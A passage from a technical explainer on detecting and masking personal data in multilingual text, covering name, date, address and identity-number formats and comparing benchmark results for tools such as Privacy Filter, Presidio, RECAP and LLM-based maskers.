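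The pattern varied between products and datasets. In one comparison, Amazon's detector missed fewer Black names than white or Hispanic ones, although that test had only 20 Black names. All three detectors did better with full names. When Mansfield and colleagues tested them on the full names of members of Congress, overall miss rates fell to 7–13%, but Amazon's and Google's detectors still missed significantly more of the Asian and Pacific Islander names.

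These results are out of date for the products, because the versions tested date from 2022 or earlier. Xiao, Lim, Pollard and Ghassemi (2023), cited by Pham and colleagues, also found demographic bias in tools that remove names from clinical records. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, but its model card gives no miss rates by group. AmBench sorts names by what they resemble, not by who has them, so it can't show whether the gaps that Mansfield and colleagues measured have narrowed.

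## How names, dates, addresses and identity numbers differ between languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from English text, where detection is easier than in many other languages. English names start with capital letters, spaces separate them from other words, and a name like "Marta Oyelaran" is spelled the same wherever it appears in a sentence. Detectors rely on all three patterns, but each one fails in some other languages.

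### Names

Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai have no capital letters, so a tagger has to recognise names without that clue. This is hardest when a name is also an ordinary word. A guide to personal names from W3C, the web standards body, gives the example of Abu Karim Muhammad al-Jamil ibn Nidal ibn Abdulaziz al-Filistini. "Al-Jamil" means "the beautiful". In English the capital J marks it as a name, but in Arabic script the name and the adjective are identical. The full name is nine words long, so a tagger trained mostly on names of two or three words may stop too early and leave the father's and grandfather's names visible.

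Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. The Chinese for "Mr Mao Zedong" is 毛泽东先生, and only the first three characters are the name. A tagger has to work out where the name ends, and including one extra character is an error under exact matching.

Missing spaces also break patterns for numbers. Many patterns begin and end with `\b`, which stands for the edge of a word, so that they don't match part of a longer number. In Python, Chinese characters count as letters, so there is no word edge between a Chinese character and a digit. The pattern `\b\d{11}\b` (eleven digits between two word edges) finds Marta's number in "phone 01514960732" but not in 电话01514960732, which means the same.

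In Finnish, Polish, Turkish and many other languages, names change their endings. In Polish, "I spoke to Anna Kowalska" is *Rozmawiałem z Anną Kowalską*, but a parcel is sent to *Annie Kowalskiej*. In Finnish, "to Virtanen" is *Virtaselle*. If a language model returns the dictionary form, "Anna Kowalska", a program that searches the text for that exact string won't find the inflected name, and the name stays in the text. Masking every repetition of a name can fail for the same reason. In Turkish, an apostrophe usually separates the ending from the name, as in *Ayşe'nin* ("Ayşe's"), and annotators have to agree on whether to include the ending in the span.

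The order of names matters when a filter uses a full name to find later, shorter mentions. In English it can look for a title and the last part of the name, such as "Ms Oyelaran". That rule fails for most of these examples from W3C:

| Full name | How others refer to the person | Last part of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | Mr Mao | Given name |
| Nguyễn Tấn Dũng | Mr Dũng | Given name |
| Isa bin Osman | Mr Isa | Father's name |
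| Björk Guðmundsdóttir | Björk | "Guðmundur's daughter" |
| María José Carreño Quiñones | Señorita Carreño | Mother's family name |

The rule works only for the Vietnamese name, and only because Vietnamese speakers use the given name even on formal occasions.

Splitting names into parts is difficult. The multilingual benchmark *REDACT* requires every full name to have its given name and family name marked separately, and this was the only one of six quality checks that the finished dataset failed. The splits were mostly right when a given name was followed by a surname, but less reliable for patronymics (names formed from a parent's name), compound surnames and other name orders.

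Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the re-identification test RAT-Bench for Malaysia, where three naming systems are common, in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. Malay names may contain "bin" (son of), which looks like an English word, or "binti" (daughter of), which looks like a typing error. Many Malaysian Indian names contain "A/L" or "A/P", abbreviations of the Malay terms for son and daughter. In the invented name "Ravi A/L Muthu", a tagger that doesn't know the abbreviation may mark "Ravi" and stop at the slash.

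A name can also have several spellings in Latin letters, and different names can share the same spelling. According to W3C, the Japanese family name 東海林 can be read as Tōkairin or Shōji, and at least three other written names also become Shōji. If a patient record has 東海林 and the model writes "Ms Shoji" in English, a filter that compares the answer with its source files by string search will find no match and may classify the name as invented.

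### Dates

The order of day and month rarely prevents software from detecting a date. O'Reilly, a publisher of programming manuals, offers a simple pattern that matches dates with slashes in either order. It matches 03/05/1990 but doesn't determine whether the date is 3 May or 5 March. The difference matters later, when software compares the date with a record or shifts it by a few days to disguise it.

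Other calendars cause detectors to miss dates entirely. Thailand counts years from the death of the Buddha, 543 years ahead of the Western calendar, so 1990 is 2533. Alongside the Western calendar, Japan counts the years of each emperor's reign, so 1990 is Heisei 2, the second year of the era that began in January 1989. Malaysian identity numbers begin with the holder's birth date, written as two digits each for the year, month and day.

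The table shows how three published rules handle the date 15 May 1990. O'Reilly's rule is the loosest. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wrote the patterns in *Code examples* for Presidio, with dots as separators. Cisco Umbrella's *Date of Birth* describes a rule in a commercial security product. For each rule, the Western and Thai dates are written with the separator that rule uses.

| How the text gives the date | NAV | Cisco | O'Reilly |
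|---|---|---|---|
| Western: 15/05/1990 | Found | Found | Found |
| Thai: 15/05/2533 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Japanese: 平成2年5月15日 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malaysian identity number: 900515 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

NAV's pattern misses the Thai date because it accepts four-digit years only if they start with 18, 19 or 20. Cisco's rule misses it because the date must fall between 1890 and the present, and 2533 is in the future. O'Reilly's pattern finds it, but only because it checks so little that it would also accept 39/39/9999. All three rules miss the Japanese date, which has characters for "year", "month" and "day" instead of slashes or dots, and they all miss 900515, which has no separators.

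Allowing years that start with 24 or 25 is an easy fix for Thai birth dates and would cover nearly every living person in Thailand. But Thai text may also use Thai digits, in which 2533 is ๒๕๓๓, and a pattern that specifies the digits 0 to 9 won't match those. Two-digit years are harder to handle, because 15/05/33 looks like a Western date in 1933. A filter that shortened this date to the year might give an age that is wrong by 57 years.

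A detector can also misread the short Japanese form. Heisei 2, May 15 is often written H2.5.15. If there is a space after the H, NAV's pattern matches "2.5.15", and software that reads the match in the Norwegian order gets 2 May 2015. Masking would still hide the date, but a filter that looks for adults' birth dates would ignore it. *REDACT*'s catalogue includes seven non-Western calendars for birth dates, so a thorough set of patterns would need far more than these fixes.

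### What a Malaysian identity number reveals

The Malaysian identity number has twelve digits, and most of them carry information. Take the invented number 900515-13-5024:

| Digits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 900515 | Born on 15 May 1990 |
| 13 | Born in Sarawak |
| 502 | Serial number |
| 4 | Female, because the last digit is even |

A region can have more than one birthplace code. The Borneo Post's *Deputy Minister says state's MyKad birth place code numbers merely allotted numbers* (2016) explains that numbers with Sarawak's original code, 13, ran short, so people from the state may have 50, 51 or 52 instead, with 53 in reserve. Software that checks only for 13 would miss some Sarawak identity numbers.

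A filter that cuts birth dates down to the year therefore has to deal with identity numbers as well. If an answer gives Marta's name and masks her date of birth but leaves her identity number, readers can still get the date from the number. Hiding the last four digits, as in 900515-13-\*\*\*\*, removes her sex but leaves her birth date and region, Sarawak. About 2.5 million people live in Sarawak. If as many were born there, spread evenly over the 29,200 possible birth dates used earlier, about 86 would share each date. Showing only the last four digits, as shops do with bank cards, is much safer. They reveal her sex and roughly which generation she belongs to, since the first of the four is usually different for people born since 2000.

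The birth date at the start of a Malaysian identity number helps detectors find the number. The *stdnum.my.nric* module of python-stdnum, a free library for checking official numbers, rejects 771305-02-1234 because there is no thirteenth month, and 770305-17-1234 because no place has the code 17. Only about 3.7% of six-digit strings are valid dates in this format, so the date test alone excludes more random numbers than the Luhn check, which 10% would pass.

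South Korean and Chinese identity numbers also contain personal details. Micro Focus' *Supported National ID Numbers* gives 820701-2409181 as a sample South Korean number. The first six digits are a birth date, 1 July 1982, and the 2 after the hyphen means a woman born in the 1900s. Its sample Chinese number, 460032197910193621, contains a region code, a full birth date (19 October 1979) and a digit for sex.

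The Chinese number also has its own checksum. A program multiplies each of the first 17 digits by a fixed weight, adds the results and divides by 11. For the sample, the total is 308, which leaves no remainder, so the last digit must be 1, and it is. The Luhn check would reject the same number because its Luhn total, 77, is not a multiple of 10. A detector therefore needs the right checksum for each country. Microsoft lists separate Presidio recognisers for the Korean and Thai numbers, both 13 digits long, each with its own pattern, cue words and extra logic. The cue words must also be in the local language. The Korean for "resident registration number" is 주민등록번호, so a list that contains only "ID number" won't help with a Korean form.

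### Addresses and other numbers

In Britain and the United States, an address starts with the smallest unit, as in "12 Mill Lane, Ormskirk", while in East Asia it usually starts with the largest. The Tokyo government's headquarters is at 東京都新宿区西新宿2-8-1, which gives the metropolis, ward, district, and then the block and building numbers, with no street name. A pattern written to match a house number followed by a name and "Street" or "Lane" misses this address, and a tagger that marks only the city leaves the exact location visible.

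Malay addresses put *jalan*, the word for "road", before the road's name, as in the invented "No. 12, Jalan Melati 3, Taman Sri Indah, 93350 Kuching". *Taman* means a housing estate, and the addresses in Chew and colleagues' work may name a *kampung*, or village, instead. A detector has to join all these parts into one span.

Some addresses consist of directions. In Costa Rica, an address might be "200 metres south of the church, the blue house". A postman could find the house from this, but it contains no postcode, and a location tagger may find no place name because every word is ordinary. A language model could recognise this as an address from the context, but a pattern would have to cover every landmark that people might mention.

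Phone numbers can vary in length within a single country. In Chew and colleagues' data, Malaysian mobile numbers starting with 011 are longer than those with other prefixes. A pattern fixed at the shorter length misses these numbers if it requires a word boundary after the last digit, and otherwise leaves their final digit visible. Malaysian landline codes also reveal the region. Kuala Lumpur and Selangor share 03, while codes for Sabah and Sarawak start with 08.

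Formats also change over time. The OECD's *Information on Tax Identification Numbers* (2023) shows that Malaysia replaced the prefixes SG and OG on personal tax numbers with IG on 2 January 2023. A pattern written for IG alone would miss the tax number in a letter from 2022. Malaysians also have a number from the Employees Provident Fund (EPF), the state retirement scheme. Chew and colleagues generate this number as eight plain digits, the same format that an order number or a date without separators can have. In one of their Malay transcripts, Presidio masked large amounts of harmless text but left the EPF number unmasked.

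### Labelling data in 13 locales

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Centific labelled more than 40,000 texts in 13 locales. A locale is a language as used in one country, so Dutch in Belgium and Dutch in the Netherlands count separately. The others include Arabic in the United Arab Emirates, Finnish, Hindi, Polish, Vietnamese, and Chinese in both China and Singapore. The texts were up to 3,500 words long.

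Meena and colleagues report about 336 local types. This equals 28 types multiplied by the 12 locales in their table, which omits Vietnamese. The figure therefore probably includes types that don't vary by locale, such as email addresses, 12 times each. They mark only nine types as different in each locale: bank account numbers, bank routing numbers, driving licences, health numbers, number plates, national identity numbers, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers. Across 13 locales, including Vietnamese, these nine types still make 117 formats to describe, with examples and exceptions.

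The project began with a pilot of 25 to 170 texts per locale, followed by training and then full production. Candidates had to score at least 85% on a test to work on production. At least two annotators then labelled each text. If their agreement fell below the locale's threshold, which was at least 85%, the text could go to an expert reviewer. Reviewers saw only 10–15% of the production data.

The annotators' most common disagreements were about the type of a number:

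| Phase | Types that annotators confused |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Social security and health numbers; tax and social security numbers; card security codes and PINs |
| Training | Health and national identity numbers; phone and bank routing numbers; usernames and SWIFT codes, which identify banks |
| Production | Bank account and card numbers; dates and card expiry dates |

Social security, health and national identity numbers are hard to classify because people in some countries use the terms interchangeably, while a list of types designed for the United States treats each as a separate number. The same problem exists in Malaysia, where the OECD notes that banks reporting to foreign tax authorities can use a customer's identity number if the customer has no tax number. The number 900515-13-5024 could then be a tax number or an identity number, depending on the form it appears on, though either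 label would do for masking.

Training raised the annotators' recall from 0.02 to 0.97 for European Portuguese and from 0.11 to 0.96 for Brazilian Portuguese. The early figures are low partly because a text counted as correct only if the annotator listed every type in it, in the right order and the right number of times. The pilots were also small, with at most 30 texts for European Portuguese.

Recall fell slightly in both Chinese locales. Meena and colleagues suggest that the lack of word boundaries made spans harder to mark. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain this result well, because the measure compared only the spans' types, not their positions.

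### Mixed languages

People who speak two languages often use both in one message. A Malaysian patient might write, "IC saya 900515-13-5024, can you check my appointment?" *IC saya* means "my identity card". An English cue list that contains "identity card" but not "IC" would miss the cue for this number, and a Malay tagger might make errors in the English half of the message.

Each Presidio recogniser is assigned to one language. NAV registers its date patterns under "nb", the code for written Norwegian, so they run only if the calling program labels the text as Norwegian. A program that picks one language for each message will use the wrong recognisers for part of a message that mixes two. Running the recognisers for both languages avoids this but creates more opportunities for false alarms.

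Languages can even mix inside a word. Korean attaches particles to nouns, so a Korean speaker might write "Marta는", the English spelling of the name followed by the particle that marks the topic. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), a study of Korean learners practising English with a language model, needed a separate label for such words. To remove personal data from the conversations, the researchers first read them and found names, universities, home cities, dates and ages. They then gave a list of these types, with examples, to Gemma, a downloadable model from Google. Reading the text first is a sensible way to write the list, but somebody must be allowed to read it.

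Tests of text that mixes languages are still limited. Chew and colleagues included a little mixing and left heavier mixing for future work. *REDACT* distinguishes borrowed words from text that switches language by the phrase or sentence, and its software can vary the amount of mixing while keeping the personal data the same. The researchers have not yet published results comparing different amounts of mixing.

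### Scripts that need more tokens

Before a language model or trained tagger can process text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and join sequences that were common in their training data. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, but W3C warns programmers that a four-character Japanese name probably needs twelve. That name takes four tokens if the tokeniser has learned one for each character, or twelve if it has to use a separate token for each byte.

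According to W3C, some Japanese names contain archaic characters that no longer occur in ordinary writing. These characters may be too rare to have their own tokens, which puts names at particular risk.

More tokens mean more chances for error. If a tagger got each token right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would tag a twelve-token name perfectly only about 89% of the time:

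$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

The decoder rules out illegal sequences of tags, which should correct some of these errors. Splitting characters into several tokens also reduces how much text fits in the context. A reach of 1,000 tokens covers about 750 words of English, but only about 330 Japanese characters if each takes three tokens. Newer tokenisers have larger vocabularies and cover common characters well, so ordinary text in a major language should be far from this worst case.

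### Why real text is scarce

A developer could address most of these problems with enough labelled text from each country, but text full of personal data generally can't be shared. If hospitals removed the personal data first, the text would no longer contain the items a detector must find. Rajgarhia and colleagues, who built the hybrid system RECAP, name the lack of labelled data and the diversity of the languages as the two main obstacles in less-studied languages.

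The real collections available to researchers are narrow. *REDACT* aimed to check its synthetic results against real text, but one candidate contains only English legal documents with four broad entity types. Another, a set of clinical notes, requires a legal agreement that would have taken too long to arrange.

Chew and colleagues based their synthetic Malaysian population on census records from 2000, the latest they could get. The licence doesn't allow them to release the records, the synthetic population or the finished test, so other researchers can repeat the method but can't run a new detector on the same texts.

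### Translating a German benchmark

Translation is one way to get labelled text in more languages. Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGraSCCo*, started with 63 German clinical texts that anyone can use. Doctors had already replaced the names and places, moved the dates, reworded some paragraphs and swapped them around within a document, and changed some diagnoses. The texts came with 1,438 labels for direct identifiers and similar details, and Baroud and colleagues added 1,140 for indirect ones, mostly times and mentions of hospitals and staff. They then took these steps:

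1. They put tags around every labelled item, so that a patient's name became `<NAME_PATIENT>John Smith</NAME_PATIENT>`.
2. GPT-4.1 corrected typing errors and wrote out abbreviations that annotators had marked.
3. GPT-4.1 translated each text into nine languages, including Arabic, Persian, Polish and Turkish. The prompt named a country for each language, such as Syria for Arabic, and told the model to replace people, streets and towns with real-sounding local ones and to use local formats for dates and postcodes.
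4. A program counted the tags in each translation and requested a new one, up to ten times, if the number was wrong.

The translations kept 99.76% of the labels. This count doesn't measure whether each tag surrounds the right words, so the human ratings also matter. Bilingual physicians and medical students rated ten documents per language on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the tags an average of 6.72 and the adaptation of names and places 6.39.

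The raters also found errors that a native speaker would notice at once. One translation mentioned a pupil in the 13th grade, which Polish schools don't have. Another mentioned a German form of assisted living that has no direct equivalent elsewhere. Some early English versions put two towns much further apart than in the original, so Baroud and colleagues changed the prompt and translated those texts again. A school year or a type of housing can help identify a patient. A detector trained on these texts would learn clues specific to life in Germany and might miss the Polish equivalents.

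Translation also made the text cleaner. The German texts contained deliberate typing errors and many abbreviations, as real notes do, and Baroud and colleagues removed both to help the translator. Some patients and doctors in the German texts also had surnames such as Alzheimer, to test whether detectors would confuse a person with a disease. Baroud and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to replace these with ordinary names, although a few may remain. The errors, abbreviations and unusual names were some of the hardest items in the original, so a good score on the translations could be misleading. Baroud and colleagues advise testing detectors on real patient records in each language before relying on them.

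Translated training data lacks any type of personal data that is missing from the original. If the German letters contain no national identity numbers, their Polish translations won't either, and a tagger trained on those translations will have no examples of the Polish format.

### Templates and locally written text

Templates can also put names in the wrong grammatical form. A developer writes a sentence with a gap for the name, and a program fills the gap from a list. In English, "I spoke to [NAME]" accepts any name. In Polish, the same template produces *Rozmawiałem z Anna Kowalska*, which is ungrammatical because both names need new endings (*Anną Kowalską*). A tagger trained on thousands of such sentences learns only the dictionary form and may miss the correct one. *REDACT* describes the multilingual data from ai4privacy as templated and limited in variety for that reason.

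Meena and colleagues had people write the texts and filled in the personal details with Faker and Mimesis, two programs that generate fake names and numbers, with extra rules for each locale. The sentences should be more natural, but the inserted details have the right grammatical endings only if a writer adjusted them.

Writing new text for each country avoids translation errors, but it still needs people who know the country. Chew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that only hinted at a person's details, for example through festivals, food or local trains. The first English versions sounded natural, but the clues were so vague that an attacker could identify only 5% of the people before any masking. The researchers corrected 61 of the 100 texts by hand, which raised the figure to 35%. In the Malay versions, the attacker could identify 7%. The researchers did not correct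 those texts and left them out of their main comparison.

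## Measured accuracy across languages

A company with customers in ten countries can run one detector for all of them or set up a separate one for each locale. A single detector is easier to maintain but may miss local names and numbers. Each vendor means something different by a "supported" language, so vendors' language lists are only a starting point for the choice.

### What "supported" means

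Amazon Comprehend, a text analysis service, detects personal data only in English and Spanish, according to AWS's *Languages supported in Amazon Comprehend*. It finds general entities, such as people and places, in 12 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend detects and redacts 14 new PII entity types* (2022) announced types for British, Canadian and Indian numbers, including Aadhaar, India's identity number. Comprehend can therefore look for an Aadhaar number in an English email, but Amazon doesn't offer this for Hindi.

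Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors* gives a less restrictive rule, under which each country-specific type works in English and in that country's own languages. The rule still wouldn't cover a British health service number in a Polish letter. Most global types, such as person names, work with "multiple languages", but the page doesn't list the languages. Google advises users to test the service on their own data.

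In Microsoft's Azure service, support depends on the entity type as well as the language, and Microsoft notes the exceptions for each type. For example, it first offered its date-of-birth type only in English and later extended it to other languages. According to Microsoft, Azure treats text as English unless the calling program specifies another language, so Malay messages sent without a language code are read as English. Specifying the language may not be enough. Khan (2025), in *Azure AI Language PII/PHI detection would not detect PII properly*, complained on Microsoft's forum that the service missed most types even with the correct format and language. The reply was that support and accuracy for identity numbers vary by language.

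Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit, supports a language once the user has installed a language model for it and adapted the recognisers. Microsoft warns that cue words depend on the language but describes patterns as independent of it. However, a pattern that looks for the edge of a word can fail in Chinese.

In all four products, a supported language is one in which the detector will run. How well it runs is a separate matter.

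### Privacy Filter in 19 languages

OpenAI reports scores for Privacy Filter in 19 languages, from two sets of tests. On PII-Masking-300k, F1 ranges from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English, with French, German, Italian and Spanish in between. These are probably scores for whole spans, because their weighted average of 0.926 matches OpenAI's span score for the full dataset.

GPT models wrote between 781 and 971 examples for each of the other 13 languages, in roughly the same format. The training data that OpenAI generated for the filter contained little or nothing in these languages.

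| Language | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| Korean | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Indonesian | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Japanese | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| Arabic | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| Urdu | 0.877 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| Turkish | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.867 |
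| Bengali | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| Western Punjabi | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Hausa | 0.801 | 0.720 | 0.758 |

The amount of pretraining text in each language probably affects accuracy more than the alphabet does. Hausa, a West African language, has the lowest score even though it is normally written in Latin letters, while Chinese does well without capital letters or spaces.

Results are worse on a third test, which consists of short sentences with a cue directly before the item. Recall is 0.956 in English but ranges from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 (Korean) in 11 other languages. Portuguese recall is 0.760, down from 0.931 in the earlier test.

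The two tests contain different kinds of text. Examples in the PII-Masking-300k format can include details around an item that help the filter, while the short sentences contain little besides the cue. The tests may also differ in their mix of entity types. The filter misses street addresses far more often than email addresses, so a test with more street addresses would produce a lower score. OpenAI gives no breakdown by type for the other languages, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the mix of types.

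If English recall is really 0.863, the figure OpenAI gives elsewhere, the other 11 languages trail English by 4 to 15 percentage points instead of 14 to 24. Korean has the highest recall of those 11 but a precision of only 0.651, so about a third of the filter's marks in Korean were wrong.

### Meddies-PII: an outside test and a rival tagger

In *Meddies-PII*, Le, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran Privacy Filter on 12 languages from OpenPII 1.5M, a newer dataset from ai4privacy. They also tested three other taggers and one of their own. The table shows F1 for the nine languages that OpenAI also tested.

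| Language | Privacy Filter, OpenAI's tests | Privacy Filter, outside test | Meddies-PII tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.934 | 0.745 | 0.878 |
| Spanish | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| Portuguese | 0.933 | 0.756 | 0.855 |
| French | 0.927 | 0.738 | 0.844 |
| German | 0.926 | 0.716 | 0.827 |
| Chinese | 0.917 | 0.572 | 0.816 |
| Korean | 0.895 | 0.554 | 0.739 |
| Indonesian | 0.887 | 0.664 | 0.848 |
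| Japanese | 0.881 | 0.549 | 0.750 |

Privacy Filter scores lower in every language here than in OpenAI's tests. The scoring probably explains part of the drop, because Le and colleagues converted every detector's labels to their own nine and required the label, start and end of each detection to match exactly. But they scored every language this way, and the drop was much larger in Chinese, Korean and Japanese (33 to 35 points) than in the five European languages (14 to 21 points). In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter scored almost as well in Chinese as in English.

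Le and colleagues, of the Vietnamese company Meddies AI, built their tagger for clinical text. They used nine language models to write a million invented medical documents in 17 languages and trained a model of about 350 million parameters on them. The tagger had the highest score of the five detectors in all 12 languages. The gain was largest in Vietnamese, where it scored 0.880 and Privacy Filter scored 0.634. They had first trained a model to write out the personal data it found, as an LLM detector does, but abandoned that version because it was slow and less accurate than its competitors.

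Korean and Japanese remained the weakest languages. A shortage of training documents probably does not explain this, since 15 of the 17 languages had the same number, 41,934. The test may be part of the cause. Four of the five detectors had their two lowest scores in Korean and Japanese, and exact matching requires a detector to find the exact boundaries of a name, which is harder when a particle can attach to the name or no space marks its end. A score that accepted any overlap would show whether the taggers found only part of these names or missed them completely, but the paper reports only exact matches.

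All of this text is synthetic, and Le and colleagues say tests on real clinical records are still to come. They also didn't include a general language model in the comparison.

### RAT-Bench in Spanish and Chinese

RAT-Bench compares taggers with a language model by measuring how many people an attacker can still identify after masking. Krčo and colleagues generated 50 texts in Spanish and 50 in Simplified Chinese, with every detail written in its usual form. The table shows the share of people the attacker re-identified.

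| Tool | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |

With 50 texts, one person is two percentage points, so the differences between languages for GPT-4.1 and Azure amount to a single text. Presidio's increase, from 24 unprotected people in English to 44 in Spanish, is far too large to be due to chance. Azure achieved its low figures while removing a lot of harmless text, in these languages as well as in English.

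Krčo and colleagues attribute Presidio's failure to the weaker taggers it relies on outside English. Any recognisers registered only for English wouldn't have run on the Spanish text either. Krčo and colleagues adapted each tool to the target language, but don't say in their description of the results which recognisers ran.

The people in these texts are the same Americans as in the English version, so the test measures the effect of changing the language while keeping American formats. It does not cover the different kinds of identity number, address and surname that a Spanish speaker in Madrid would have.

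### The same people in English and Malay

The Malaysian version of the benchmark changes the formats too. Chew and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write conversations about the same 100 invented Malaysians in Malaysian English and in Bahasa Malaysia, the national language. The tools ran with their default settings. Sonnet also acted as the attacker, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the masking with two prompts, Anthropic's and one called Rescriber.

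To measure damage to the text, they used BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares runs of one to four words in the masked text with the original:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of runs of *n* words in the masked text that also occur in the original, and BP is a penalty for text that has become shorter. An unchanged text scores 1. Take "The nurse will call Marta tomorrow about the new prescription" and replace "Marta" with a placeholder. Nine of the ten words survive, but only seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven runs of four, because every run that included her name has changed. BLEU is then

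$$\left(\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} \times \frac{5}{8} \times \frac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$$

Correct masking therefore lowers BLEU as well, though much less in a long text with a few personal details.

The table shows the share of people re-identified when details were explicit, averaged over the "easy" and "hard" texts.

| Tool | Malaysian English | BLEU | Bahasa Malaysia | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
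| No masking | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Haiku, Rescriber prompt | 26% | 0.83 | 23% | 0.77 |
| Haiku, Anthropic's prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |
| TEM (random word swaps) | 62% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.25 |
| UniNER | 55% | 0.65 | 62% | 0.87 |
| Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |
| GLiNER | 62% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.49 |
| Scrubadub | 68% | 0.77 | 65% | 0.41 |

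Presidio seems to protect Malay speakers slightly better than English speakers, but only because it destroyed so much of the text. If a tool changes words at random and a share *q* of the words survives, $p_n$ is about $q^n$ and BLEU is about $q^{2.5}$. A BLEU of 0.17 then means that only about half the words survived, or fewer if the changed words were adjacent. Presidio also left fewer people identifiable in the hard Malay texts (28%) than in the easy ones (52%). Unusual formats normally make detection worse, so Presidio was probably removing many details by accident. An English tagger that mistakes unfamiliar Malay words for names could produce this result.

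Privacy Filter, by contrast, removes too little. By the same estimate, it changed only 2% or 3% of the words and left 63% of the people identifiable. On easy texts in Malaysian English, it did better than Haiku with either prompt, with 18% re-identified against 21%. Its re-identification rate rose to 42% on easy Malay texts and 83% on hard Malay texts.

This benchmark counts a single missed phone number as a complete failure, which helps explain the gap between this result and the filter's F1 of 0.887 in Indonesian, a language closely related to Malay. The filter also has no labels for occupation, race or marital status, so it leaves some clues in the text in any language.

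Haiku's results barely changed between languages. Its two prompts scored 23% and 29% in Malay, a difference that could be due to chance. On hard Malay texts, both prompts left 37% of people identifiable.

In the American benchmark, most tools hardly reduced re-identification when texts only hinted at a person's details. Masking helped more in Malaysian English, where the attacker identified 35% of people from such texts before masking, but only 18% after Privacy Filter, 2% after Presidio or GLiNER, and 1% after Haiku with the Rescriber prompt. The researchers had strengthened many of the clues by hand, which may have made them easier for both the tools and the attacker to spot.

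Failing to filter out some numbers matters more in Malaysia than it would elsewhere because, as Chew and colleagues explain, common payment systems there can show or confirm the account holder's name when somebody enters a bank account or mobile number. Someone may therefore be able to get a name directly from an eight-digit or ten-digit number that a filter leaves in an answer. However, each of the nine kinds of direct identifier appears in only 11 or 12 texts per set, which is too few to show reliably which numbers each tool misses.

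The paper also points out that recognisers written for Malaysia could improve the results of tools like Presidio. Its test measures how the tools perform when an organisation installs them unchanged, as is common, but not how well properly adapted versions would work.

### RECAP in 13 locales

Rajgarhia and colleagues ran the best test of local adaptation. They compared RECAP, which combines country-specific patterns with GPT-4o, against a tagger and against GPT-4o alone. The table shows F1 scores for exact boundary matches.

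| Locale | Tagger | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Belgium | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Chinese, Singapore | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, China | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Norwegian | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
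| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Polish | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Vietnamese | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Arabic, UAE | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

RECAP beats GPT-4o in every locale, and the gains are largest where GPT-4o missed the most. In European Portuguese, RECAP found 56% of the items and GPT-4o found 25%, although RECAP's precision was lower (0.69 against 0.88). In Belgian Dutch, RECAP's recall was 79% against GPT-4o's 49%, and its precision was slightly higher. GPT-4o can read Dutch and Portuguese, but it seems to lack reliable knowledge of the local number formats, which a pattern specifies.

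The results for Dutch texts from Belgium and the Netherlands differ by 21 points, more than the gap between Finnish and Polish. Country may therefore matter as much as language, but the samples were small (45 Belgian texts and 105 from the Netherlands), and the Belgian texts may have been easier.

The tagger column is much less reliable. The taggers were general-purpose models with labels such as person, organisation and place, while RECAP's list has more than 300 types. A tagger with no label for tax numbers can't find them in any language. The systems were also scored on different numbers of items. In Vietnamese, the published counts are 242 for the tagger and 2,250 for RECAP, so the tagger's higher F1 doesn't mean it would protect people better. In Swedish, the counts are 253 and 1,615.

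The Swedish and Vietnamese locales are also the only ones where the tagger was made for a single language. Both taggers found over 80% of their items, while none of the multilingual taggers in the other 11 locales found more than 35%. The two groups can't be compared, because the single-language taggers had much shorter answer keys, so the gap doesn't show that each language needs its own tagger.

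Even GPT-4o and RECAP were not always scored on the same items. In Polish, the counts add up to 354 items for GPT-4o and 640 for RECAP, so the improvement from 0.49 to 0.60 is uncertain. The Portuguese and Belgian comparisons are more reliable because the totals are equal or nearly equal.

### Languages with very little data

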